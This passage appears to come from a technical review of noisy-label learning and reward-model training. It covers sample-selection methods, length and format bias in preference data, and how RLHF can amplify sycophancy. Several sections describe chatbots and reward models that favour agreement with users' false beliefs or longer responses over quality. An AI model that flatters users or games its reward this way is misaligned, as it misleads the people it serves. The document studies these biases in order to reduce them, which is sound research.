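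A test of this kind came only recently, in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which began with symmetric noise on Waterbirds. With 30% of labels flipped, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 52.9% for AFR, which upweights high-loss examples when it retrains a network's last layer. Accuracy fell less, from 91.0% to 68.9%, for KNN-RAD, which first corrects labels by comparing similar images.

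They then flipped labels only in the minority groups, which are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Since there are only two classes, every flipped label matches the bird's background. As the flip rate in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. At 60%, most labels on waterbirds on land are wrong, so changing a label to match its neighbours can replace a correct label with a mistaken one. On CelebA, where they flipped labels only for blond men, accuracy fell less, from 79.4% to 63.7%.

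Jo and colleagues' own method, POTER, still reached 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA at the 60% rate. It needs a trusted set of images with correct labels and known backgrounds. It weights each training image by how closely its features match the minority images of the same class in that set, and uses no measure of difficulty. Images labelled "waterbird", for instance, are compared with trusted waterbirds on land. A waterbird on land mislabelled "landbird" is compared with trusted landbirds on water. It differs from them in both bird and background, so it should get little weight, while correctly labelled waterbirds on land should get a lot.

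The weights come from optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one collection of points into another with the least total movement. For each training image, f measures how much extra weight on that image would increase the movement needed to match the trusted images. The image's training weight is proportional to e^(−f/τ), so a small τ concentrates the weight on the closest matches. The trusted set supplies information lost because 60% of the training labels are wrong, so the result does not show that a model could recover the correct minority from the training labels alone. Jo and colleagues leave open what happens if the trusted set lacks one of the groups.

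### How small-loss selection can entrench an error

Discarding high-loss examples can raise the share of wrong labels in a dataset. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 preference pairs, all 100 wrong labels fall in the region of 140 pairs. A developer correctly estimates the error rate at 10% and discards the 100 pairs with the highest losses. If the reward model has settled at 71% for the longer response in the region, the wrong labels there have a loss of 0.34 and the correct ones a loss of 1.24, so the 40 correct labels are discarded. If at least 60 pairs elsewhere also have losses above 0.34, the other 60 discarded labels are correct too. The remaining 900 labels then include all 100 wrong ones, which raises the error rate to 11% overall and 100% in the region. When training continues, every label left in that region favors the longer response.

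A loss threshold is a poor filter for asymmetric noise, which swaps labels between two particular classes. Shin, Ha and colleagues (2020) compared it with symmetric noise on CIFAR-100 in *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* With 40% symmetric noise, wrong labels had clearly higher losses than correct ones, but with 40% asymmetric noise, wrong and correct labels had similar losses.

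Shin and colleagues therefore combined loss with the variance of the label's predicted probability over recent epochs. This variance differs from the uncertainty of a prediction near 50/50, because a model can give a label 50% at every epoch with no variance. Their method discards many high-loss examples and favours examples whose label probability is high but fluctuates. With asymmetric noise on CIFAR-100, it reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 47.3% for Co-teaching and 45.3% for ordinary training. At a 40% swap rate, however, the correct label is still the most common one for every class.

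Selection can also leave some classes with few examples. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection*, counted how many images of each class remained after two kinds of filter, one that keeps examples with small losses and one that discards examples whose predictions change. Both filters kept many images from classes that the network recognised easily and few from the others. The imbalance grew during training, because a network that sees few images of a class doesn't get better at recognising it, so the filters keep discarding images of that class.

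Their remedy has several copies of the network's last layer vote on which examples to keep, and trains a different copy on those examples. It also samples more often from classes with few remaining images. With the same small-loss rule as Co-teaching, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 45.7% to 69.9% when 40% of labels were wrong in a way that depended on the image.

The second part would need changing for preference data, where the only recorded classes are "left response won" and "right response won". These can stay balanced even if the filter removes every pair that the shorter response won. A developer who suspects a length bias can count words and restore the balance between longer and shorter winners, but the filter doesn't detect annotator habits that nobody has thought of.

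### Watching how an example is learned

A single loss measures an example at only one point in training, so several methods track each example over time. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for keeping correctly labeled examples that have high losses because they come from rare groups the network has had little chance to learn. The method averages each example's loss over several epochs, limiting the influence of extreme values, and then subtracts an allowance that is larger for examples it has seldom selected. This gives rare examples a chance to be used in training, and the method keeps them if their losses fall.

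Xia and colleagues tested five kinds of label noise, including symmetric, asymmetric and image-dependent noise, always with correct labels in the majority. In one experiment, they cut the digits 0 to 4 to 1% of their usual number, so these digits made up about 1% of the training images, and added asymmetric noise at a rate of 10%. The rare digits made up 0.09% of the images selected by Co-teaching and 0.60% of those selected by the new method. Accuracy rose by nearly 30 points, although the rare digits were still under-represented.

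Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023), in *Late Stopping*, use the time that a network takes to learn a label. They record the first epoch by which the network has predicted the recorded label several times in a row, remove some of the examples that it learns last, and start again with a fresh network. To compare this signal with loss, they ranked 45,000 training images, 40% of them with wrong labels, and checked the last 5,000 in each ranking:

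| Data and noise | Wrong labels among the 5,000 highest losses | Wrong labels among the 5,000 learned last |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, image-dependent | 77.3% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 84.7% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100, image-dependent | 42.6% | 91.8% |

In the last row, picking images by high loss was barely better than picking them at random, while time to learn still worked well. On CIFAR-10 with real mistakes by human annotators, Late Stopping had a smaller advantage in final accuracy, reaching 85.2% compared with 83.8% for Co-teaching.

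The wrong labels that Late Stopping failed to remove are more relevant to length bias. Yuan and colleagues examined the images with these labels in CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise. In the order of learning, the images came at about position 22,300 on average with their wrong labels, and later, at about 28,500, with their true labels restored. The images resembled typical members of the wrong class, so the wrong label was easier to learn than the right one. Yuan and colleagues conclude that such examples are a problem for every method that selects by difficulty.

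Under symmetric noise, only a small share of wrong labels are learned early. If annotators favour length and a reward model learns length before quality, most wrong labels could be learned early. In the region containing 140 pairs, the model would then learn the 100 wrong labels early and the 40 correct ones late, so Late Stopping would remove the correct ones.

Newer work has refined these signals but still relies on the same assumption. Like *Late Stopping*, *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) aims to keep correct but difficult examples. It acknowledges that most selection methods, including its own, rely on networks fitting correct labels before wrong ones. *LiLAW* (2025) compares scores for finding wrong labels in CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise. Its best score beat seven earlier measures after only three epochs, but another of its scores also ranked many hard,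 correctly labelled images as suspicious.

Two papers from 2026 argue against using a single difficulty score. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, report that widely used scores largely reflect whether an example fits the shortcut and are a poor measure of how hard the real task is for that example. They score the two separately and train on as little as 10% of the data. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) warns that signals of bias can mix with label noise and the difficulty of the task itself. Its method looks for the same suspected shortcut in several representations of the data, because a pattern blurred in one may be clearer in another.

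Separating the shortcut from the task would help a developer find the pairs where length and quality favor different responses, but it would not show which labels on those pairs are right. A shortcut that annotators also follow can appear just as clearly in every representation.

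## Are labels that favour length or agreement easy or hard for a reward model?

Upweighting hard examples weakens whatever preference the first model follows, so its effect on a biased rule depends on whether the reward model has learned that rule. Published evidence on whether reward models learn such rules is fairly clear for length and weaker for agreement.

### How strongly annotators favour agreement

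In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic model to predict the annotator's choice from these features.

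All else equal, a single feature changed the chance that annotators preferred a response by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Annotators also favoured truthful responses. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. A reward model like that disagrees with roughly 28% of labels, and a preference that shifts choices by about 6 points can't account for many of those disagreements.

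Agreeing with a user is an error only when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore graded the user's claim as well as the response. A language model classified each claim using categories such as valid, contested and invalid, and rated each response on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. Its verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of human experts on 92.9% of 99 held-out test items.

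In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask questions and vote on the answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which holds judgments from annotators in five countries. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three datasets.

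The averages hide large differences between kinds of claim. The table gives the same gap, in percentage points, for three of them:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, annotators favoured endorsement much less when a moral claim was invalid than when it was contested, so they were paying some attention to its merits. Chatbot Arena voters favoured endorsement most when the claim was invalid. The gap in favour of endorsement was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8), but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5).

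Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human preference data show a much weaker general preference for flattery than people often assume. They also point out that even correct labels can teach a reward model to favour agreement itself, because the more agreeable response is usually better if most users' claims are valid.

### Unstable judgments and shared ones

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether annotators' choices are stable enough to count as preferences. They borrow the idea of a "non-attitude" from public opinion research, which found in the 1960s that many people give nearly random answers when a survey repeats a question months later. Similarly, annotators who have to rate a routine greeting must give a number even if they have no opinion of it.

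In two datasets of human ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency systematically pushed the results in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These two figures alone don't rule out random answering. Someone who picks numbers at random between 0 and 100 averages 50, so removing such people shifts the mean of any item whose real rating is far from 50. In a preference pair, random answers only pull the result towards a tie.

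In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped the choices people had just made between texts, and people didn't notice 91% of the swaps. Asking annotators to review their own labels is therefore unlikely to catch many occasional mistakes, and even less likely to catch habitual ones.

The rater state bias that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose would be harder still to notice. If working conditions push most of a workforce the same way for months, the annotators still agree, so their labels pass any quality check based on agreement. Most public evidence of strain comes from moderators of harmful content, with much less about people who rank chatbot responses, and preference datasets rarely record workload or breaks. If such a shift exists, the labels it produces would be consistent, which usually makes labels easy to learn.

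### Do annotators lean on these habits more in close calls?

Upweighting uncertain examples can amplify a bias that affects annotators mainly when two responses are close in quality, as in the earlier example of near-ties. The closest evidence on labels that favour agreement comes from a second experiment by Sharma and colleagues. They collected 266 common misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, using the probability that Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, assigned to each being true. They paired each misconception with one response that endorsed it persuasively and another that corrected it and explained why.

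Crowd workers without internet access chose between a correction of a user's misconception and a persuasive falsehood that agreed with it. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This fits the idea that people choose whichever response sounds convincing when they can't tell which is right. It doesn't show that people prefer agreement itself, because the crowd workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they could have chosen a falsehood only because it was written persuasively.

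The reward model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness. It usually scored the explained correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. This figure is a share of misconceptions, so it doesn't show how confident the reward model was about each one. An entropy weight would emphasise these pairs if the model was unsure about all of them, but would give them little weight if it was confidently right about some and confidently wrong about others.

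The evidence for length is more indirect. The clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' medical comparisons tended to choose longer answers, but this doesn't show that length mattered more when two answers were equally accurate.

### Many mild judgments against a few strong ones

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when annotators' choices lead a reward model to favour agreement. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and what they call mixed pairs, where one response agrees with the belief and the other corrects it. Let P be the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing response in such a pair. The mixed-pair bias statistic for a prompt is

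B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over its mixed pairs

If a Bradley–Terry reward model can match the annotators' preferences exactly, B equals the average reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. A positive B means agreeing responses get a higher reward on average.

B is an average of log odds, so it can be negative even when annotators usually prefer agreement. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, and that the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of all mixed comparisons. But the log odds are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for each of the nine and ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is −0.09.

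The emphatic rejections count for this much only if the reward model can give the bad responses their own low score. A cruder model that adds the same bonus to every agreeing response would learn a bonus of 0.16, which fits the overall win rate of 54%. If a developer then weights each pair by the entropy of a well-calibrated first model's prediction, the mild pairs get a weight of 0.67 and the emphatic ones 0.06. The emphatic rejections then contribute very little to training, and the crude model's bonus rises to 0.38. This is the near-tie effect again, since the pairs with confident predictions were keeping the bonus low.

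Real reward models never match the preferences exactly. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which B is 0.32 but the fitted model scores agreement slightly lower on average. They also prove that the model must score agreement higher on average if B is large enough compared with the model's error. For instance, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by 2 percentage points on average, any B above 0.22 is enough.

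The average reward reliably determines whether training makes a chatbot agree more often only when training changes the chatbot slightly. Suppose that every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and the tenth, which is excellent, has a reward of 5. Corrections average 0.5, so agreement has the higher average reward. If the chatbot starts out agreeing half the time and the penalty for drifting from the original model has a strength of 5, it ends up agreeing 51% of the time. With a penalty of 1, training shifts the chatbot much further towards the excellent corrections, and it agrees only 15% of the time. Rare agreeing responses with very high rewards could have the opposite effect.

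Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreement earns a higher reward in practice, using factual questions that come with a wrong suggestion from the user. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and says they think it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

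Agreeing responses had the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the share was similar for all three reward models. Shapira and colleagues sampled several responses from a chatbot and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, the chosen response agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement earned a higher average reward, and less often on the other prompts. The researchers also cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed its sycophancy problem to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

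Some of the reward gap may have nothing to do with agreement, because the two instructions could also have changed the tone and length of the responses, and the researchers didn't control for either. If the gap does reflect agreement, labels that favour agreement are easy for some prompts and hard for others. For about a third of these prompts, a label that favours the correction would be a hard example for the reward model, and for the rest, a label that favours the false belief would be. Upweighting hard examples would therefore push the model towards the correction on the first group and towards the false belief on the rest.

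### Confident predictions follow length

The position is much clearer for length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preference pairs:

- WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to general questions.
- Stack has answers from the technical site Stack Exchange, with the number of upvotes deciding which answer counts as preferred.
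- RLCD has dialogues in which a language model wrote one response normally and another under instructions to do worse, so no human labelled them.

In the preference datasets Singhal and colleagues used, the labels favoured the longer response only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward models' scores still depended heavily on length. Across eight sampled responses per prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. On held-out pairs, the same models agreed with 61.5%, 70% and 80% of the labels, respectively.

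The researchers averaged each training pair's reward margin over training. Most pairs stayed close to zero, which means the model never scored either response much higher than the other. Where the margin was large and positive, the label usually favoured the longer response. Where it was strongly negative, meaning the model scored the rejected response much higher, the label mostly favoured the shorter one.

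Confident predictions were therefore mostly for bias-aligned pairs, and the hardest pairs were mostly bias-conflicting. This pattern fits a first model that relies on length, in which case upweighting hard examples can reduce the bias. Whether upweighting would also improve the ranking depends on how many of the hard pairs have correct labels, which can't be determined from the margins. Some of the short winners were surely better answers, and others were chosen by mistake or upvoted because they were posted first.

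Singhal and colleagues suggest that length bias arises because reward models fail to learn anything clearer from most of their data. Results from a reward model trained on harmlessness labels support the view that length matters only where it helps to predict the labels. The model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, presumably because brief refusals are often harmless, and training a chatbot on those scores didn't make its responses longer.

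Length also accounted for much of the chatbots' gain in reward during reinforcement learning, which trains them to score higher with the reward model. Average responses grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. When the researchers compared rewards before and after training among responses of similar length, only 2% of the total gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where responses were already close to the maximum length.

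Another test replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close the chatbot's responses came to a target length. A panel of language-model judges preferred the resulting WebGPT responses to those of the untrained chatbot 56% of the time, compared with 58% after training with the reward model. On the other two datasets, rewarding length did slightly better than the reward model. The judges may favour length, but they were not choosing on length alone, because the longest of eight responses from the untrained chatbot won only 48% of the time on WebGPT.

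### Training only on pairs the model is unsure about

Singhal and colleagues also ran something close to a direct test of focusing on uncertain examples. Suspecting that a set of "easy" pairs was teaching the reward model to favour length, they ranked the training pairs by average margin, kept the central half and trained a new reward model on it. This removed both the pairs the first model got confidently right and those it got confidently wrong. The table compares the result with two other changes to the training data. Each cell gives the correlation between reward and length, then accuracy on held-out pairs:

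| Training pairs | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72, 61.5% | 0.55, 70% | 0.67, 80% |
| Low-confidence half | 0.67, 58.8% | 0.31, 59.5% | 0.57, 77.2% |
| Balanced for length | −0.13, 52.6% | −0.09, 61.9% | 0.62, 73.1% |
| All, plus mismatched pairs | 0.35, 62.5% | 0.37, 72.6% | 0.43, 80% |

Training on the low-confidence half reduced both accuracy and the correlation with length on every dataset, so focusing on uncertain pairs did not amplify the length bias. On WebGPT, the reward model lost almost a quarter of its accuracy above chance but only 7% of its correlation with length. On Stack, it lost about half of its accuracy above chance and 44% of the correlation. RLCD was the only dataset where the correlation fall was proportionally larger than the accuracy fall. The comparison is rough, and some of the lost accuracy may come from training on half as much data.

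The low-confidence pairs are also not a random sample of the annotators' behaviour. If the first model's confidence rises with the difference in length between two responses, a pair can get low confidence because its responses are about equally long. Removing the confident pairs then removes most of the large differences in length, which would weaken the correlation with length even if annotators relied on length just as much in the remaining pairs.

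After reinforcement learning with the new reward models, the chatbots' responses averaged 141 tokens on WebGPT (compared with 230 after standard training), 244 on Stack (compared with 257) and 97 on RLCD (compared with 94). The large drop on WebGPT is surprising because the correlation hardly moved. It may be that a reward model trained on pairs that differ little gives smaller rewards overall, so the drift penalty keeps the chatbot closer to where it began. Tripling that penalty with the original reward model similarly shortened WebGPT responses, to 120 tokens. The judges preferred the new chatbots' responses to those from standard training only 44% of the time on WebGPT and Stack, and 50% on RLCD.

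Singhal and colleagues also tried the reverse selection, removing the central pairs and training on the confident ones. The margins showed the same pattern as before, which suggests that a fairly small amount of data is enough to teach a strong preference for length. When they removed only the easiest pairs from RLCD, the remaining margins clustered closer to zero, and RLCD began to look like WebGPT.

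The other two methods in the table use information besides the model's confidence. Balancing discards pairs until the longer response wins as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference. It eliminated the correlation on WebGPT and Stack but greatly reduced accuracy there, and it had little effect on the correlation on RLCD. Each mismatched pair combines a prompt's own rejected response with a response to another prompt, and the relevant one is labelled as better. These pairs reduced the correlation on every dataset without reducing accuracy, probably because length doesn't help the model tell which response belongs to the prompt.

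### Newer measurements of length and format

Reward models built on newer language models show the same pattern. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* trained standard reward models on Anthropic's dialogues and tested them separately on pairs that the longer response had won, about 58% of the total, and pairs that the shorter one had won:

| Reward model built on | Accuracy when the longer response won | Accuracy when the shorter response won |
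|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 80.9% | 47.6% |

From these figures, pairs in which the shorter response won make up 42% of the test data but about 62% of the first model's mistakes and 66% of the second's. If the first model made mistakes at the same rates on its training data, Just Train Twice with λ = 6 would raise these pairs' share of the training weight from 42% to 54%. The second-stage model would then be trained on slightly more evidence for brevity than for length. However, the method would also repeat every pair in which the longer response won and the first model got the label wrong.

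Training the Qwen model not to rely on length raised its accuracy to 65.7% when the preferred response was short and lowered it to 73.6% when the preferred response was long, while its overall accuracy barely changed. Many of the short preferred responses were evidently hard because of their length, not because the reward model couldn't judge their content. The preference for length also had a limit, as reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or dipped slightly.

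Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found similar preferences for formatting. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of preferred responses and 32% of rejected ones, while bold text appeared in 7.6% and 4.5% respectively. GPT-4 mostly showed stronger preferences when used as a judge. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, 43% of the responses it preferred used bold text, compared with 17% of those it rejected.

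The researchers also removed one kind of formatting from a response and scored both versions with reward models. One model was trained on a mixed dataset in which bold text appeared in 2.4% of preferred responses and 1.7% of the others. It scored the bold version higher 95.5% of the time. This shows the direction of the bias more than its size, because when two responses are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for bold text decides every comparison.

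A reward model can learn such a preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed all the pairs containing lists from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and a reward model trained on the rest preferred lists 51% of the time. Adding pairs in which the version with a list always won raised this to 77.5%, though these pairs made up only 0.7% of the dataset, or at most about 500 pairs. The same proportion of pairs in which the bold version won raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. Because a reward model can learn these patterns from a few hundred examples, biased labels of this kind should soon become easy, with a low loss.

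UltraFeedback had weaker format biases than the other datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, and the preferences were based on those scores.

### Why agreement may behave differently

In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, annotators favour length and agreement by similar margins. The longer response wins about 58% of pairs. In the pairs that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time when the two differed in agreeableness. But almost every pair has a longer response, and far fewer have a more agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples, of which about 18,000 contained a claim that a response could agree with. In 40% of these, the two responses were equally agreeable. If the sample was the full 50,000, agreement can influence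 the label in only about a fifth of pairs.

Agreement is also more complicated to learn than length. A reward model can detect length from the response alone, but to reward agreement it has to infer what the user believes and whether the response endorses it. Users often imply their beliefs, and responses can endorse them through selective framing. Shapira and colleagues warn that even a purpose-built detector would have trouble telling neutrality from soft endorsement. A reward model may therefore learn to reward agreement late in training, or only where users state their views outright.

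Until the reward model learns to recognise agreement, labels that wrongly favour it could be hard or uncertain examples, and upweighting them would teach the model to favour agreement sooner. Singhal and colleagues found the opposite for length, so their low-confidence test is a poor guide to labels that favour agreement. Open flattery is probably more like length, since a few stock phrases are enough to identify it.

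A stronger language model might recognise users' beliefs sooner, which would make labels that favour agreement easy for it. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which sycophancy tended to increase with model size. The three reward models they tested differed little, but none was large by current standards.

Which labels are hard also depends on who provides them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because people with a misconception tend to pick the response that agrees with it. Chatbot Arena's voters judge responses to their own prompts, and they showed by far the strongest preference for endorsing invalid moral claims, though the three datasets differ in many other respects. If most voters prefer responses that endorse such claims, the labels that favour the correction are in the minority and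 probably hard. In Community Alignment, where annotators leaned slightly towards the correction, the hard labels would more often be the sycophantic ones.

A developer could check this for a particular dataset by grading a sample of pairs, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, and selecting those where the user is wrong. The developer could then compare the reward model's average loss on labels that favour agreement with its average loss on labels that favour correction. The comparison would need repeating during training, since which group has the higher loss can change as the model learns.

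## Does preference training work better on hard pairs or on easy ones?

Several groups have trained chatbots or reward models with more emphasis on either hard or easy pairs. Most of their results favour easy pairs, but the groups measure difficulty in different ways, and most of the labels come from AI judges.

Many of the results below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. The raw win rate is the share of comparisons that the chatbot wins. Because the judge tends to favour longer answers, the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for length.

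### FocalPO and badly misranked pairs

DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model misranks. Liu and colleagues, who proposed FocalPO, cite earlier evidence that DPO rarely corrects these pairs anyway. FocalPO therefore multiplies the DPO loss by p^γ, where focal loss would use (1 − p)^γ:

FocalPO loss = −p^γ log p

Differentiating this with respect to the margin gives the gradient weight

p^γ (1 − p)(1 + γ log p)

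Liu and colleagues used γ = 0.05. For comparison, they also trained a version that emphasises misranked pairs, using the focal loss factor with γ = 1. The weights are:

| Label probability p | DPO | FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | Emphasis on misranked pairs, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

FocalPO still favours hard pairs, weighting a pair at p = 0.1 about seven times as heavily as one at p = 0.9, compared with nine times under DPO. By Liu and colleagues' formula, the weight peaks near p = 0.1, where the model clearly disagrees with the label, although they describe it as highest for margins close to zero. Only extreme disagreements lose much of their weight.

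With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FocalPO had a raw win rate of 49.8%, compared with 47.5% for DPO, and a length-controlled win rate of 54.7%, compared with 48.2%. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the raw rate rose from 18.6% to 20.1% and the length-controlled rate from 20.6% to 22.5%. In both cases the gain was larger after adjusting for length, so longer answers don't explain the gain. The version that emphasised misranked pairs did worse than DPO.

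That comparison is uneven because the two versions differ from DPO by very different amounts. The version with γ = 1 gives a pair at p = 0.1 about 52 times as much weight as one at p = 0.9. As the table shows, it does this mainly by reducing the weight of pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and it adds hardly any to the misranked ones. This version may have done worse because the model learned too little from the easy pairs.

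FocalPO may differ less from DPO in practice than the table suggests. The Mistral model's implicit reward was 0.01 times the logarithm of a probability ratio. For p to fall to 0.1, the logarithms for the two responses must differ by about 220 in the wrong direction, which probably happens for few pairs.

In the 140-pair region, where 100 labels wrongly favour the longer response, FocalPO would settle at a probability of about 74% that the longer response is better, compared with 71% for DPO and 63% for the version that emphasises misranked pairs. All three would still rank the longer response first.

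### Dropping the hardest half

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, remove hard pairs completely. Their method, Selective DPO, works as follows:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a model on each half with DPO.
2. Use each model to compute the loss on every pair in the other half.
3. Do this for three random splits, and average the three losses for each pair.
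4. Train the final model on the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss, starting with the easiest.

Difficulty in this sense is fairly stable. Gao and colleagues recorded when each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters began to reliably rank each of 300 test pairs as labelled. The order in which a model learned the pairs was similar across runs with different training data. For each model, this order had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the order by held-out loss.

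On UltraFeedback, the dataset labelled by GPT-4, dropping the hardest half helped a great deal:

| Model | Measure | DPO on all pairs | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Raw win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Length-controlled | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Raw win rate | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 24.9% |

The benefit came from removing the hard pairs, since shuffling the easy ones worked about as well as sorting them.

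Most, but not all, of the improvement remains after adjusting for length. The Mistral model's raw win rate was 2.6 points below its length-controlled win rate under DPO, but 1.8 points above it under Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses and suggest that biased data may be the cause. FocalPO shifted the gap between the two rates in the opposite direction, so favouring easy pairs doesn't always affect length in the same way.

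The Mistral model also did worse at mathematics, scoring 14.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues say this happened because many of the discarded pairs involved mathematics and because the model often gave a correct answer in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised accuracy to 28.6%.

Held-out loss has an advantage over training loss because a model can't memorise the label of a pair it has never seen. Nothing in the other half of the data predicts a randomly flipped label, so its loss should be high. But a habit that annotators share appears in both halves. In the 140-pair region, Selective DPO would therefore discard the 40 correct labels before any of the 100 wrong ones, as small-loss selection does.

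### Are the hardest pairs mislabelled?

Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs do harm mainly because they exceed the model's capacity, rather than because their labels are wrong. As part of their evidence, they trained three Qwen 2.5 models on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small dataset known for its quality. They estimated that the 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on the easiest 64% of pairs, the 7-billion one on the easiest 71%, and the 14-billion one on the easiest 81%. These estimates are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model, scored by the reward model ArmoRM. All three models are small by current standards, and if the trend continues, a much larger model might gain little from dropping any pairs.

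They also flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of this dataset, but the Mistral model did no better. On UltraFeedback, flipping the labels that ArmoRM identified as wrong raised the Mistral model's length-controlled win rate only from 15.1% to 15.4%.

The first of these tests, the failed flip, shows only that most of the hardest 40% had usable labels. A sizeable minority could still be wrong, because flipping a group of labels also turns every correct label into a mistake, so it helps only if more than half of them are wrong. Suppose 10% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, all of them among the hardest 40%. A quarter of that group is then wrong, and flipping the whole group raises the overall error rate from 10% to 30%.

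Gao and colleagues' examples point to such a minority. Around the point where performance began to decline, the labels were correct but the tasks were hard, such as adding two very large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. Among the hardest examples, some labels were probably wrong. One prompt asked for punctuation in a line about a ferry trip. The rejected response punctuated it, while the preferred response went on to describe the coastal towns, fjords and glaciers along the route. In another example, the correct answer was "Yes", but the preferred response was an effusive paragraph about passports and tickets.

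In these examples, the label wrongly favours the longer response and is hard for the model. Singhal and colleagues found the reverse in their data, where the shorter response was preferred in most of the hardest pairs. The easiest pairs in the Argilla data suggest why. Their preferred responses are short and clear, while the rejected ones are full of giggles and exclamations, so the models had evidently learned to rate that style lower. A few examples can't show how common this is, but dropping the hardest pairs could remove length bias from one dataset and concentrate it in another.

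### Flipping labels that ten reward models reject

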